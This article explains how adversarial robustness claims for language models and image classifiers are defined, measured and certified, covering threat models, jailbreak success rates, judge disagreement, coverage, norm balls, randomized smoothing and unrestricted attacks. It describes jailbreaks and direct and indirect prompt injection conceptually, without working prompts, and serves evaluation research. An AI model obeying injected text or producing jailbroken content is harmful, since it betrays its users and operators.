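# Robustness claims for language models when any input is allowed

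## What does a robustness claim say, and what can it cover?

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning system to keep behaving acceptably when somebody chooses its inputs to make it fail. Researchers first studied it in programs that sort things into categories, such as spam filters and image classifiers. In the textbook case, an attacker changes the pixels of a cat photograph too slightly for a person to notice, and the classifier labels the picture guacamole. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. Most image research limited the attacker to small changes, within a fixed numerical distance of the original, so it was clear which attacks a test had to consider.

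People who attack a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, can type whatever they like, while people who attack an image classifier have to stay close to the original image. Rando, Zhang and colleagues, in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, trace this difference to the kind of failure each attacker wants to cause. A classifier's right answer depends on its input. If an attacker replaces a photo of a cat with a photo of a dog and the classifier answers "dog", the classifier is correct, so the attacker can make only small changes to the cat photo. A chatbot should never write instructions for making explosives, whatever the prompt, so the attacker can use any prompt.

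Much of the research on attacking language models concerns jailbreaks and prompt injection. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. Prompt injection is text from an attacker that a model obeys instead of the instructions of its user or operator (whoever built the application around the model). The survey *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) gives two mild examples, a support bot that recommends a competitor and a translation tool that writes code. Neither output is harmful in itself, so a test for harmful content alone would miss both. The attacker doesn't have to be the user. The glossary in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), compiled for the US standards agency NIST, defines an injection as indirect when it arrives through a resource the attacker controls. That resource could be a web page or an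 email that the model reads on the user's behalf.

Red teaming is the search, by people or programs, for inputs that make a system misbehave. A judge, also a person or a program, then decides which attempts worked. The usual summary figure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack goals judged to have been reached under a stated procedure. Success can be hard to judge. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that, when an attacker asks for fake news, writes an obviously joking headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and adds that it is false. A judge that only looks for refusal phrases finds none and records a success, but a human reader may see nothing that could hurt anyone.

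An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. If a filter blocks every message containing the word "refund", an attacker who knows this writes "money back". In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) consider tests without adaptive attacks of very little use, because existing attacks were tuned against existing defences and may fail against a new one for reasons a determined attacker would soon get around.

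### The parts of a complete claim

*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) defines a robustness claim as an explicit assertion that an identified system will maintain stated acceptable behaviour under specified conditions and according to stated acceptance criteria. For a language model under attack, the claim has six parts: the system and its version, the inputs and access the attacker has, the attacker's goals, the test of success, the budget (the attempts, computation, time, money or skill allowed), and the result with its uncertainty. The parts that describe the attacker make up the threat model, a statement of the attacker's goals, permitted actions, knowledge and resources.

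Of the items on that list, "the model resists jailbreaks" includes only a broad kind of attack and perhaps the model. Carlini and colleagues explain that without a threat model, a claim about a defence is often either impossible to falsify or trivially false. One jailbreak refutes this claim if it is read strictly, but if it is read loosely, its author can dismiss any jailbreak as not the kind that was meant.

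The version matters because developers change their systems, often without announcing it, and because customers usually reach a model plus filters. For its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by Timm, Struppek and colleagues, the safety research organisation FAR.AI tested two successive versions of xAI's Grok for universal jailbreaks, which are single attacks that work across a broad set of harmful requests. Ten expert-built attacks were universal for biological threats on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. In every other domain, the newer version had a comparable or greater number of universal jailbreaks. Applying the Grok 4.3 results to Grok 4.5 would therefore have overstated the number for biological threats and understated it in some other domains.

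An attacker's access ranges from typing into a chat window (black-box) to holding the model's parameters and computing with them (white-box). The limits of that access are easy to leave unstated. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreaks, covers both kinds of attacker but excludes anyone who can retrain the model or write the opening words of its answer. Those exclusions are reasonable for a study of prompts, but an attacker can do both things to a model whose parameters are public, so any result obtained under the exclusions should state them.

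A robustness claim also needs to specify the attacker's goals, since a model may refuse to help with weapons but agree to write fake product reviews. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) defines the threat model as a triple: a success criterion *s*, a probability distribution *D* over harmful requests (the goals), and conditions *C* that cover the attacker's constraints, resources and information. A separate step specifies how to combine the outcomes of single attempts into one rate, for instance whether one success in many tries counts as a success.

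The success criterion alone can substantially change the reported success rate. Wan and colleagues ran one automated attack on Llama-3 with 520 harmful requests and gave the same 520 replies to eight automated judges. The measured success rate was 1.9% with one judge and 7.7% with another; a human annotator, the paper's first author, put it at 5.0%. Wan and colleagues also reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 23 did not define harm. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), working from 6,642 human-checked labels, found that the automated judges it tested were often close to random guessing on the outputs of attacked models. Its annotators looked only at the doubtful cases, replies that one automated judge had already flagged as harmful, so this result is compatible with the high agreement other work reports. Judges agree about plain refusals, which are most of the data, but disagree about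 the replies that determine the success rate. In the study by Wan and colleagues, the eight judges agreed on 928 of 1,040 replies from two models, and the 112 on which they disagreed included 39 of the 48 successes the human had found.

On budget, Timm and colleagues compared two ways of assembling attacks from the same pool of techniques. Of 1,000 attacks assembled at random, 63 (6%) were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 385 of 500 (77%) assembled by experts. The model and success criterion were the same, and the main difference was skill. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, concludes more generally that a harm rate is a property of the model, the procedure for eliciting harm, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling taken together, not of the model alone. Changing any of the last four changes the rate even if the model stays the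 same.

The leaderboard is also a good specimen of a claim with nearly every part filled in:

| Part of the claim | What Timm and colleagues reported |
|---|---|
| System and version | Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in the week of July 13, 2026 |
| Inputs and access | Combinations of 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources; no search that adapts to the target's replies |
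| Attacker's goals | Help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, or explosive weapons, or with cyberattacks |
| Test of success | An attack is universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of requests in at least one domain |
| Budget | 1,000 attacks assembled at random and 500 assembled by experts |
| Result | At random: 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, none for the other two, with 95% confidence intervals |

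A complete claim can still be modest. This one does not cover an attacker who revises each attempt after reading the refusal, and the report itself warns that finding no failures "does not guarantee security". But readers can see this gap because the second row states it. The summary "The model resists jailbreaks" would fit the Claude Fable 5 result and a test of ten prompts copied from a forum equally well.

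### Three forms of claim

Even with every part filled in, claims about robustness come in three logically different forms.

A *universal claim* is the claim that no input *x* in the set *S* of allowed inputs causes failure. Here, a certificate is a universal claim about a stated set of inputs and a stated failure, together with a mathematical proof.

A *measured rate* is a claim that a particular procedure, with a particular budget, found failures on *k* of *n* goals. Nearly all published jailbreak figures have this form.

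A *probability bound* is the claim that, when inputs come from a stated distribution *D*, the chance of a failure is at most *p*. When the evidence is a random sample, the bound comes with a confidence level.

Language models add a wrinkle, because many of them choose their words partly at random and may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. Damianakis and Psounis therefore write the attacker's aim as

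sup over *x* of Pr[ Judge(*R*, *O*) = True ],

where *x* is the attacker's text, *R* the model's reply and *O* the attacker's objective. The supremum ("sup") is the highest success probability that any text can reach or approach. A universal claim sets a ceiling on that quantity, ideally zero. A probability bound concerns an average over the inputs that *D* makes likely, and a measured rate is whatever one search happened to achieve.

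The forms also differ in what would refute them. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) points out that a single counterexample refutes a certificate but not a reported success rate, since the rate already allows for failures. Challenging a measured rate requires repeating the procedure and getting a different number, while challenging a probability bound requires a fresh sample from *D* with too many failures.

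Evidence for one form of robustness claim may not support another. The most common mistake is to infer a universal claim from a low measured rate, because a poor search can miss inputs that would succeed. Carlini and colleagues describe image defences that disrupted the gradients, the signals an attack program uses to choose how to change a picture. The attacks stopped working, but pictures that fooled the classifier still existed, and attackers could find them by obtaining the gradients another way.

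A measured rate also does not give a probability bound. Red teamers pick prompts that seem likely to work, so their prompts are not a sample of what users, or even other attackers, will send. Kaur lists three conditions for reasoning from test to deployment: enough trials to tell signal from noise, test inputs that represent those in deployment, and robustness that extends beyond the particular items tested. A red-teaming exercise may meet the first condition and fail the other two. A fourth condition is an accurate judge, for the reasons above.

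A probability bound does not help much against an attacker. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion random inputs, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure. Such a system may be excellent for ordinary use, but an attacker does not draw inputs at random, and one who has learned where the failure lies needs only one attempt. So a tiny *p* does not show that failures are absent, and an attacker's search may still succeed every time.

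The universal claim implies the other two, but only within *S*. If nothing in *S* causes failure, no search confined to *S* will find a failure, and no distribution confined to *S* will produce one. Suppose a proof covers every version of a given question with up to three altered characters. It does not cover the same question in French, which an attacker could ask. The certificate therefore supports a statement about real attacks only if those attacks stay in *S* and the proof and the test use the same definition of failure.

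"Robustness" is also used in a sense that doesn't fit neatly with any of these. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes resistance to the worst allowed attack from stability, which is how little the distribution of outputs shifts under small changes to the input. A model that gave the same harmful answer to every rewording of a request would score perfectly on stability.

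### Four meanings of coverage

Red-teaming reports often say that a test was broad or had good coverage. Coverage is how much of something a test has examined, and that could refer to at least four things: inputs, types of attack, search effort or probability.

Input coverage is the share of allowed prompts that a tester has tried. For language models it is effectively zero and will stay there. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000⁵⁰, or 10²⁵⁰, possible 50-token sequences. A tester who ran a trillion prompts a second for a century would cover about 3 × 10²¹ of them, leaving more than 10²²⁸ untried for each one tried. Fifty tokens is a short paragraph, and current models accept far longer inputs.

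Sampling does not solve this problem. Most of those sequences are gibberish, and Damianakis and Psounis note that a search drawing uniformly from them would try almost nothing but unproductive text, while one that makes small edits to known attacks stays close to them. Nobody could collect a uniform sample large enough to show that only one sequence in 10¹⁰⁰ causes failure, and even that rate would leave 10¹⁵⁰ sequences that do.

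Coverage of attack types is the share of a list of techniques, or of combinations of technique and target, that a test includes. It can be high even when the test covers almost none of the possible inputs, and it depends on who drew up the list. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) classified three major benchmarks by technique and target and found that they had no combination in common. A test can also include every technique on a list and still try very few of the attacks that use them. The 67 techniques in FAR.AI's pool combine into more than 10⁸ distinct attacks, so a random draw of 1,000 tries at most one in 100,000 of them. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) asks testers to document their coverage of two separate lists, one of attack methods and one of harmful subjects.

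Coverage of search effort is how close the test's effort comes to a real attacker's. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) proposes reporting the number of attempts needed to reach a chosen success rate, such as 90% of harmful requests, because two attacks with similar success rates on a single attempt can need very different numbers of attempts to reach it. A test that stops at ten attempts covers only attackers who make ten or fewer, however varied its prompts are.

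Coverage of probability is the share of likely traffic that the evidence represents. A few thousand prompts sampled from real use can represent most of what ordinary users will type, although they are a tiny fraction of all possible text. The same sample may include no prompts from skilled attackers. Specialists don't all use the term "coverage" the same way. Jung and Szyller use it for how widely failures occur among their test cases, which is a finding about the model, whereas the other senses describe the test.

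There are too many prompts (10²⁵⁰) to check one at a time. That alone does not rule out a universal claim, because a proof can cover any number of cases at once. Such a proof needs a mathematical description of the allowed inputs and an exact definition of failure. Image research had both, although the slightly altered versions of a single photograph are also far too many to check individually.

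## How did image research bound the attacker, and what did the bound leave out?

A computer stores a digital picture as a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cat, horse and truck, has pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so each picture is a list of 3,072 numbers. Image researchers used the distance between two such lists to limit the attacker. They took a picture *x* from a test set and let the attacker replace it with any picture *x* + *δ* in which the change *δ* was no larger than a limit *ε*.

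### The norm ball

A perturbation set contains the changed versions of an input that an attacker may use. A norm ball is a perturbation set containing every input within a fixed distance of the original, as measured by a norm, which gives the size of a list of numbers. The ball's shape depends on the norm. The L∞ norm of *δ* is the largest change to any single number. The L2 norm is straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An L∞ limit lets the attacker alter all 3,072 numbers slightly, while an L2 limit also allows a larger change to a few numbers if the others hardly change.

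Carlini and colleagues give a common measure of robustness inside the ball, the expected worst-case loss:

E over (*x*, *y*) of [ max over *x′* with *D*(*x*, *x′*) < *ε* of *L*(*f*(*x′*), *y*) ].

Here *f* is the classifier, *y* the right label for *x*, *D* the distance, and *L* the loss, which grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. The maximum is the loss on the most damaging picture in the ball around one test picture, and the expectation E averages this loss over test pictures, so the measure is worst-case over the attacker's changes but average-case over starting pictures. Most papers report a simpler measure, robust accuracy, which is the share of test pictures for which the classifier correctly labels every picture in the ball.

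The usual L∞ limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255. Researchers rescale colour values from 0–255 to 0–1, so the attacker may move each value by up to eight of the original levels. A green value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, which gives 17 possibilities. If none of a photograph's 3,072 values is very dark or very bright, the attacker can choose among 17³⁰⁷², or about 10³⁷⁸⁰, pictures. That is about one in 10³⁶¹⁸ of the 10⁷³⁹⁸ pictures that the format allows.

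A simplified classifier shows how such small changes can matter. It computes its score for "cat" by multiplying each of the 3,072 numbers by a weight and adding up the results, and its weights have an average size of 0.1. Changing one number by 8/255 typically moves the score by about 0.003. An attacker who changes all of them, lowering those with positive weights and raising those with negative ones, moves it by about 9.6. Real networks are more complicated, but a standard attack, projected gradient descent, uses the same approach. It computes whether raising or lowering each number would do more damage, takes a small step in that direction, brings any number that has passed the limit back within it, and repeats. The most successful defence, adversarial training, runs this attack while the network is learning and trains it to label the altered pictures correctly.

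### Comparable scores and certificates

Testers assume that an altered picture inside the ball keeps the original's correct label. If the original shows a horse and no pixel value has moved by more than eight levels, they assume the altered picture still shows a horse. A program can therefore score any number of altered pictures without a person looking at them. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, runs the same four attacks, together called AutoAttack, against the models listed for a given norm and limit.

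A stated limit also determines which attacks can refute a defence. Carlini and colleagues say that if the designers claim robustness to L2 changes of up to 1.5, an attack must stay within that limit to refute the claim. Fooling the model with small L∞ changes instead reveals something useful about it, but does not refute the claim.

The best measured result for CIFAR-10 comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), which trained a network on 300 million synthetic images. The record still stood when *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined all 98 defended models in this category of the leaderboard, the newest of which dated from 2024.

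| Model, tested on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ limit of 8/255 | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Early adversarial training (2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Small network with a certificate (2020) | 44.73% | 32.64% (32.24% proved) |

Six years of work on a toy problem raised robust accuracy from 44% to 74%, but the defences also lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures. Bunzel compared each defended model with an undefended one of the same or a similar design, and found that the defended models on this list were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on those pictures.

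Even these figures may be too high. A tester cannot search the whole ball, so a picture counts as safe when the attacks fail on it. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) points out that the measured figure is an upper bound on the true one, because a stronger attack might succeed where the first ones failed. One model briefly looked better than the record holder, with 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, until another attack lowered the figure to 73.10%. A certificate supplies a lower bound. For the small network in the table, attacks show that robust accuracy is at most 32.64%, and a proof shows that it is at least 32.24%, so the true figure, though low, is known to within 0.4 percentage points.

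Bartoldson and colleagues also measured how robustness grew with network size and the quantity and quality of training data, and extrapolated that the score would plateau near 90%. In a small study, they then showed people the altered pictures that had fooled their best network. They estimated that people would also score about 90%, because roughly a tenth of the altered pictures no longer fitted their original labels. One picture of a horse, once altered, no longer looked like a horse to the people who saw it. Scoring by program assumes that altered pictures keep their original labels, and this assumption fails for some pictures even at the standard limit.

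The ball also made certificates possible. One method, randomized smoothing, works for networks of any size. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) worked out exactly how much it can guarantee. The method turns an existing classifier *f* into a new one, *g*. To label a picture, *g* makes many copies, adds random noise to every pixel value in each copy, runs *f* on each one, and returns the most common label. The noise follows a bell curve (Gaussian) with standard deviation *σ*.

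Suppose there are two classes, and *f* answers "horse" for a share *p* of the noisy copies of *x*, where *p* is more than half. An attacker now moves the picture by *δ*. If *δ* is short compared with *σ*, the noisy copies of the new picture fall in much the same region as the old ones, so the share of "horse" answers cannot drop far. The proof finds out how far it can drop:

1. Nothing is known about *f* except that it answers "horse" with probability at least *p* around *x*. So consider every classifier of which this is true, and find the one that does worst after the move.
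2. That worst classifier divides the space of pictures with a flat boundary at right angles to *δ*, with "horse" on the side the attacker is leaving. The argument resembles the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics.
3. Now only the position along the direction of *δ* matters, and in that direction the noise is a one-dimensional bell curve. For the "horse" side to have probability *p*, the boundary must lie *σ*Φ⁻¹(*p*) away from *x*. Here Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*, and Φ⁻¹ reverses the calculation.
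4. Moving the picture a distance ‖*δ*‖ towards the boundary reduces the probability of "horse" to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − ‖*δ*‖/*σ*). This stays above one half as long as ‖*δ*‖ < *σ*Φ⁻¹(*p*).

So *g* keeps its answer for every change with an L2 norm below *R* = *σ*Φ⁻¹(*p*). With more than two classes, the radius becomes

*R* = (*σ*/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B)),

where *p*_A is a lower bound on the probability of the top class and *p*_B an upper bound on that of the runner-up. For example, with two classes, *σ* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is about 1.28 and *R* about 0.64. An attacker who moves the picture by 0.5 can reduce the share of "horse" answers to 61% at worst, so *g* still answers "horse".

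The guarantee has two limits. The tester estimates the probabilities by sampling noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence, which can be very high but never 100%. The noise also determines the shape of the set of changes the guarantee covers. Cohen and colleagues prove that if we know only the class probabilities of *f*, Gaussian noise can guarantee against exactly the changes in an L2 ball of radius *R*.

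The guaranteed balls are also small. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of pictures at a radius of 0.5, and for 12% at a radius of 3. A radius of 1 allows a change of 255 levels in a single pixel, or of eight levels in each of a thousand pixels. RobustBench's L∞ limit for ImageNet is 4/255. An attacker who changes each of a picture's 150,528 numbers by that much produces a change with an L2 norm of about 6.

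### Do real attackers keep their changes small?

By 2018 the norm ball was the standard limit on the attacker in research on defences, much of which was presented as security research. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) asked which real attackers faced such a limit. They sorted attackers by the inputs those attackers could submit and looked for a plausible example of each kind.

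| What the attacker may submit | A case that Gilmer and colleagues give |
|---|---|
| A given input, changed so that nobody can tell | None found |
| A given input, changed visibly but with its content kept | A pirated boxing match, cropped or refilmed to get past a copyright filter |
| Any input that looks or sounds ordinary | A television advertisement that gives hidden commands to a voice assistant |
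| Any input that carries certain content | Spam, or malware that must still run |
| Any input at all | A face shown to a stolen phone to unlock it |

The norm ball is closest to the first row of the table, the only row without a case. An attacker may prefer a change that nobody notices, but will usually accept a visible one if it works. Attackers on language models belong in the lower rows. Someone typing jailbreaks into a chatbot can submit anything, as in the last row, while someone hiding an injection in an email that a person will also read may need the email to look ordinary.

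Researchers often justified the small-change limit with the example of an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to make self-driving cars crash. Gilmer and colleagues reply that this attacker could cover the sign with a bag or knock it over. That takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Self-driving cars have to handle missing signs anyway, because the wind can blow them down.

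The distance between two pictures is also a poor measure of how different they look to people. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is barely visible, but it changes most of the pixel values and puts the result far outside any commonly used *ε*-ball. An *ε* large enough to include the shifted picture would also include pictures that look obviously different.

In the paper's simplest attack, the "test set attack", the attacker submits unmodified pictures until the classifier makes a mistake. A defence that lowers accuracy on such pictures makes the classifier less secure against this attack. Based on the table of CIFAR-10 results, an attacker would need about 19 pictures on average to find an error with the undefended network, and about eight with the adversarially trained network of 2018.

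Gilmer and colleagues also attacked the best-defended classifier for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Nobody had broken it within its stated L∞ limit, but its accuracy fell to 0% when they altered only the background and left the digit clearly readable. In another attack, which needed no knowledge of the network, they drew a line across the picture at a random angle. Half the time they found an error within six tries.

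Defenders of the norm ball accept most of this. Carlini and colleagues call the setting highly limited and agree that it does not match real threats. They value it because it is well defined, and because a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers. *RobustBench* (2020), the paper that introduced the leaderboard, likewise treats robustness to small changes as necessary but not sufficient. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) still devotes a section to why attackers limited to small changes deserve study.

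The claim of necessity holds if a real attacker can do everything the ball allows and more. Someone who uploads image files can set every pixel exactly, so they could cause any failure inside the ball. The claim is less certain for an attacker who has to hold a printed sign in front of a moving camera, since the camera may not capture the exact pixel values.

Ian Goodfellow, an author of both papers, argues in a dissenting passage of the 2018 paper that security depends on whether an attacker can easily find and repeat errors, not on how much of the input space the errors fill. A simple attack that takes one calculated step from each picture covers a vanishingly small part of the ball but still finds an error most of the time in an undefended network. How much ordinary accuracy to give up for a defence then depends on how often such attackers are present. In one comparison that the paper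 reprints, a defence was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

According to Gilmer and colleagues, the researchers who made the norm ball standard meant it as a toy problem that would be easy to score, and expected a solution to carry over to harder problems. By 2018, Gilmer and colleagues say, the best solutions came from training directly for the score and did not seem to carry over. Whether solutions carry over is the central question in the dispute, and experiments can test it.

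### Attacks from outside the ball

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced a test called ImageNet-UA. The attacker still starts from a given photograph but distorts it in one of six ways that the defence's designers are not supposed to have trained against. One attack warps the picture as if it were printed on rubber. Others add fog, snow or a striped texture, alter the compressed JPEG version of the file, or make changes limited by a third norm, L1. In each case a program searches for the most damaging version. Random snow had little effect on the classifiers, but lighter snow with flakes chosen by the program produced confident errors.

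Each attack runs at six strengths, because a defence can work against weak distortions and fail against strong ones. The score for an attack is the sum of the classifier's accuracies at the six strengths, divided by the same sum for networks trained against that attack, times 100. A score of 100 means that the classifier does as well as if its designers had known which attack to train against. The overall score is the average over the six attacks.

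An ordinary network averaged 14.0 against the six unforeseen attacks. Training against L∞ changes of size 4 raised this to 42.3, so training within the L∞ bound also helped against attacks outside it. Increasing the training size from 4 to 16 raised the score against L∞ attacks from 72.1 to 89.1 but lowered the average against the unforeseen attacks from 42.3 to 37.5. An evaluator who tested only with L∞ attacks would therefore have ranked these two networks in the wrong order for robustness to unforeseen attacks.

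Among the single-norm defences, training against L2 changes did best, scoring 50.7. Training against both norms took twice the computation and scored 50.9. Networks trained for a particular attack scored above 80 against it, so a large gap remained. Both sides of the dispute can find support in these results, because robustness to small changes partly carried over to changes outside the bound, but beyond a certain point better scores within the bound went with worse results outside it. The test covers six kinds of distortion, which stay unforeseen only while designers leave them out of training, as Kang and colleagues ask.

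Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, had already dispensed with the original picture. They trained a generator, a program that turns random numbers and a class label into a new picture of that class. They then searched for random numbers that produced a picture the target classifier got wrong, while a second classifier checked that the picture still resembled the intended class. They defined an unrestricted adversarial example as any realistic picture *x* for which *f*(*x*) ≠ *o*(*x*), where *f*(*x*) is the target classifier's label and *o*(*x*) is the label people would give. Because this definition doesn't measure distance from an original picture, the correct label has to come from people.

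Song and colleagues asked five workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk to choose a label for each picture or say that none applied, and took the majority answer. On ordinary MNIST digits, the majority matched the known label 99.6% of the time. The team used MNIST, SVHN (photographed digits) and CelebA (faces, which the classifier sorted into male and female) because workers would find these less ambiguous than CIFAR-10.

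| Defence and data | Success of small-change attacks | Success of generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| First certified defence, MNIST | at most 35.0% (proved) | 86.6% |
| Second certified defence, MNIST | at most 5.8% (proved) | 88.8% |
| Adversarial training, MNIST | 10.4% | 85.2% |
| Adversarial training, SVHN | 59.9% | 84.2% |
| Adversarial training, CelebA | 20.5% | 91.1% |

The two columns measure different things. A small-change attack's success rate is the share of existing pictures that it can turn into errors. The classifier had already got all the generated pictures wrong, so their success rate is the share that people recognised as the intended class. The 88.8% therefore means that when the search produced a picture the classifier misread, the picture was usually a legitimate digit, not that the classifier misreads nearly nine digits in ten. This is enough to show that many such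 failures exist and that a program can find them. The certificates remain correct, as Song and colleagues say, because they never covered these pictures.

Failures outside the ball may be so plentiful because networks assign far more pictures to each class than people would. Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted it until an ordinary CIFAR-10 network assigned at least 90% probability to a class such as cat. By one estimate, the pictures they collected for a class varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, compared with about 20 for natural photographs of a class. Many of these pictures look like noise to a person. Networks with the highest robust accuracy still accepted far more pictures as members of a class than people would. But it is unclear whether calling noise a cat should count as an error, since noise has no right label, and this problem arises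 in any test that allows every possible picture.

### The bird-or-bicycle contest

Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, proposed a contest with a very simple task. A classifier labels a picture "bird" or "bicycle", or abstains. The attacker may submit any picture. The contest's announcement, *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018), suggests taking new photographs, editing existing ones, rendering a scene in 3D or using a generator.

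A picture counts only if every human judge agrees that it obviously shows a bird, or that it obviously shows a bicycle. The organisers discard pictures of a bird riding a bicycle and pictures of random noise. If the classifier answers "bicycle" for even one picture that the judges unanimously see as a bird, the attacker has broken the defence.

Abstaining never counts as a mistake, so a classifier may abstain on everything an attacker sends. To rule out a classifier that always abstains, the organisers required correct answers on at least 80% of a private set of ordinary bird and bicycle pictures. Attackers would get the full code and parameters of each defence so they could design attacks for it. The first defence to survive 90 days would win half of the prize money, and successful attackers would get the other half.

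Brown and colleagues planned a warm-up before any prizes, using three fixed sets of attacks: 1,000 pictures altered within an L∞ ball, 1,000 shifted or rotated ones, and 100 altered within an L2 ball. The organisers scored each classifier on the 80% of pictures it classified with the most confidence. Their baseline, a standard network trained on ImageNet, classified every unaltered picture correctly and 92.2% of the shifted and rotated ones, but only 1.6% of the L∞ set and 4.0% of the L2 set. In January 2019 Hongyang Zhang and Xin Li entered a defence that scored 95% or more on all three attack sets. An entry by Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato, dated December 2019, scored 100% on everything.

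The organisers announced that they were checking this last entry and preparing to launch the full contest. Their public notices still describe the warm-up as under way and the prize stage as yet to come, so the prize stage appears never to have opened, and the contest produced no evidence about how a defence would fare against unrestricted attacks. The perfect warm-up score was measured against three known sets of pictures, two of them from norm balls. Brown and colleagues had expected the warm-up to attract defences that handled only those attacks.

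The contest's design is still instructive because it shows what an unrestricted test needs to be well defined. The norm ball had limited what the attacker could submit. It had also supplied the right answer for each submission, because the altered picture inherits the label of its original, which Gilmer and colleagues call label propagation. The contest removed the limit and used human judges to supply the right answers. A defender claims that the classifier never confidently confuses a bird with a bicycle in any possible picture. Anyone can refute that claim with a single picture, which is judged under rules set in advance.

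This works because Brown and colleagues chose two classes that people can reliably tell apart, and excluded every picture on which people could not. If the classes had been a hundred breeds of dog, many disputes would have been about the right label. Allowing abstention also helps, because the classifier only has to abstain on strange pictures rather than label them.

However, human judging limits how many attacks can be tested, whereas a program can score millions of altered pictures inside a norm ball. Attackers in the contest could choose any picture, but people had to look at each one, so the rules allowed each team only ten attacks a day. Surviving 90 days would not have proved the defender's claim either, since the attackers might have missed a mistake.

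A chatbot's refusal resembles a classifier's abstention, and its users are as free to choose their inputs as the contest's attackers were. But judges agree much less often on whether a reply is harmful than on whether a picture shows a bird.

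## What could replace the distance limit for text?

A norm ball both limits the attacker and determines the right answer, but text has no obvious distance that could do the same. Before chatbots became common, researchers who attacked language programs used meaning as the limit instead. They mostly attacked classifiers, such as programs that sort film reviews into positive and negative. An attacker could reword a review as long as its meaning stayed the same, which kept the right label the same too.

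### Word swaps that should keep the meaning

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) shows that an attack can need very little rewording. A classifier correctly rated "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative, but rated it as positive after an attack program changed "film" to "films".

A reader can always tell two different sentences apart, so "too small to notice" cannot define an attack on text. Morris and colleagues use a list of conditions instead. The attacker starts from an input *x* that the model *F* handles correctly and changes it into *x*_adv. The attack succeeds if *x*_adv achieves the attacker's goal and satisfies every constraint that applies to this attacker, written C₁(*x*, *x*_adv), C₂(*x*, *x*_adv) and so on. They sort the constraints into four kinds and illustrate them with "Shall I compare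 thee to a summer's day?"

| Constraint | Requirement | A change that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | The meaning stays the same | "a winter's day" |
| Grammaticality | The change adds no grammatical errors | "Shall I compares thee" |
| Overlap | Few characters change | Heavy misspelling throughout |
| Non-suspicion | A reader would not suspect tampering | "Am I gonna compare thee" |

The constraint should depend on the attacker. A student trying to get a plagiarised essay past a checker needs correct grammar. Someone uploading an altered copy of a pirated book does not need to avoid suspicion, because readers already know what they are downloading.

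Morris and colleagues then checked two well-known attacks, GeneticAttack and TextFooler. Both swap words for supposed synonyms until the classifier makes a mistake. They find the synonyms with word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words with similar meanings. The attacks accept a swap if the similarity between the two words' lists is above a threshold.

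People compared the original and altered reviews and rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the meaning was the same. Morris and colleagues wanted an average of at least 4 ("agree"), but TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70. A grammar checker found that 38% of all the changes introduced errors (50% for TextFooler and 32% for GeneticAttack). In one case, TextFooler turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier changed its rating from positive to negative, which is hard to call a mistake because the new wording is less favorable.

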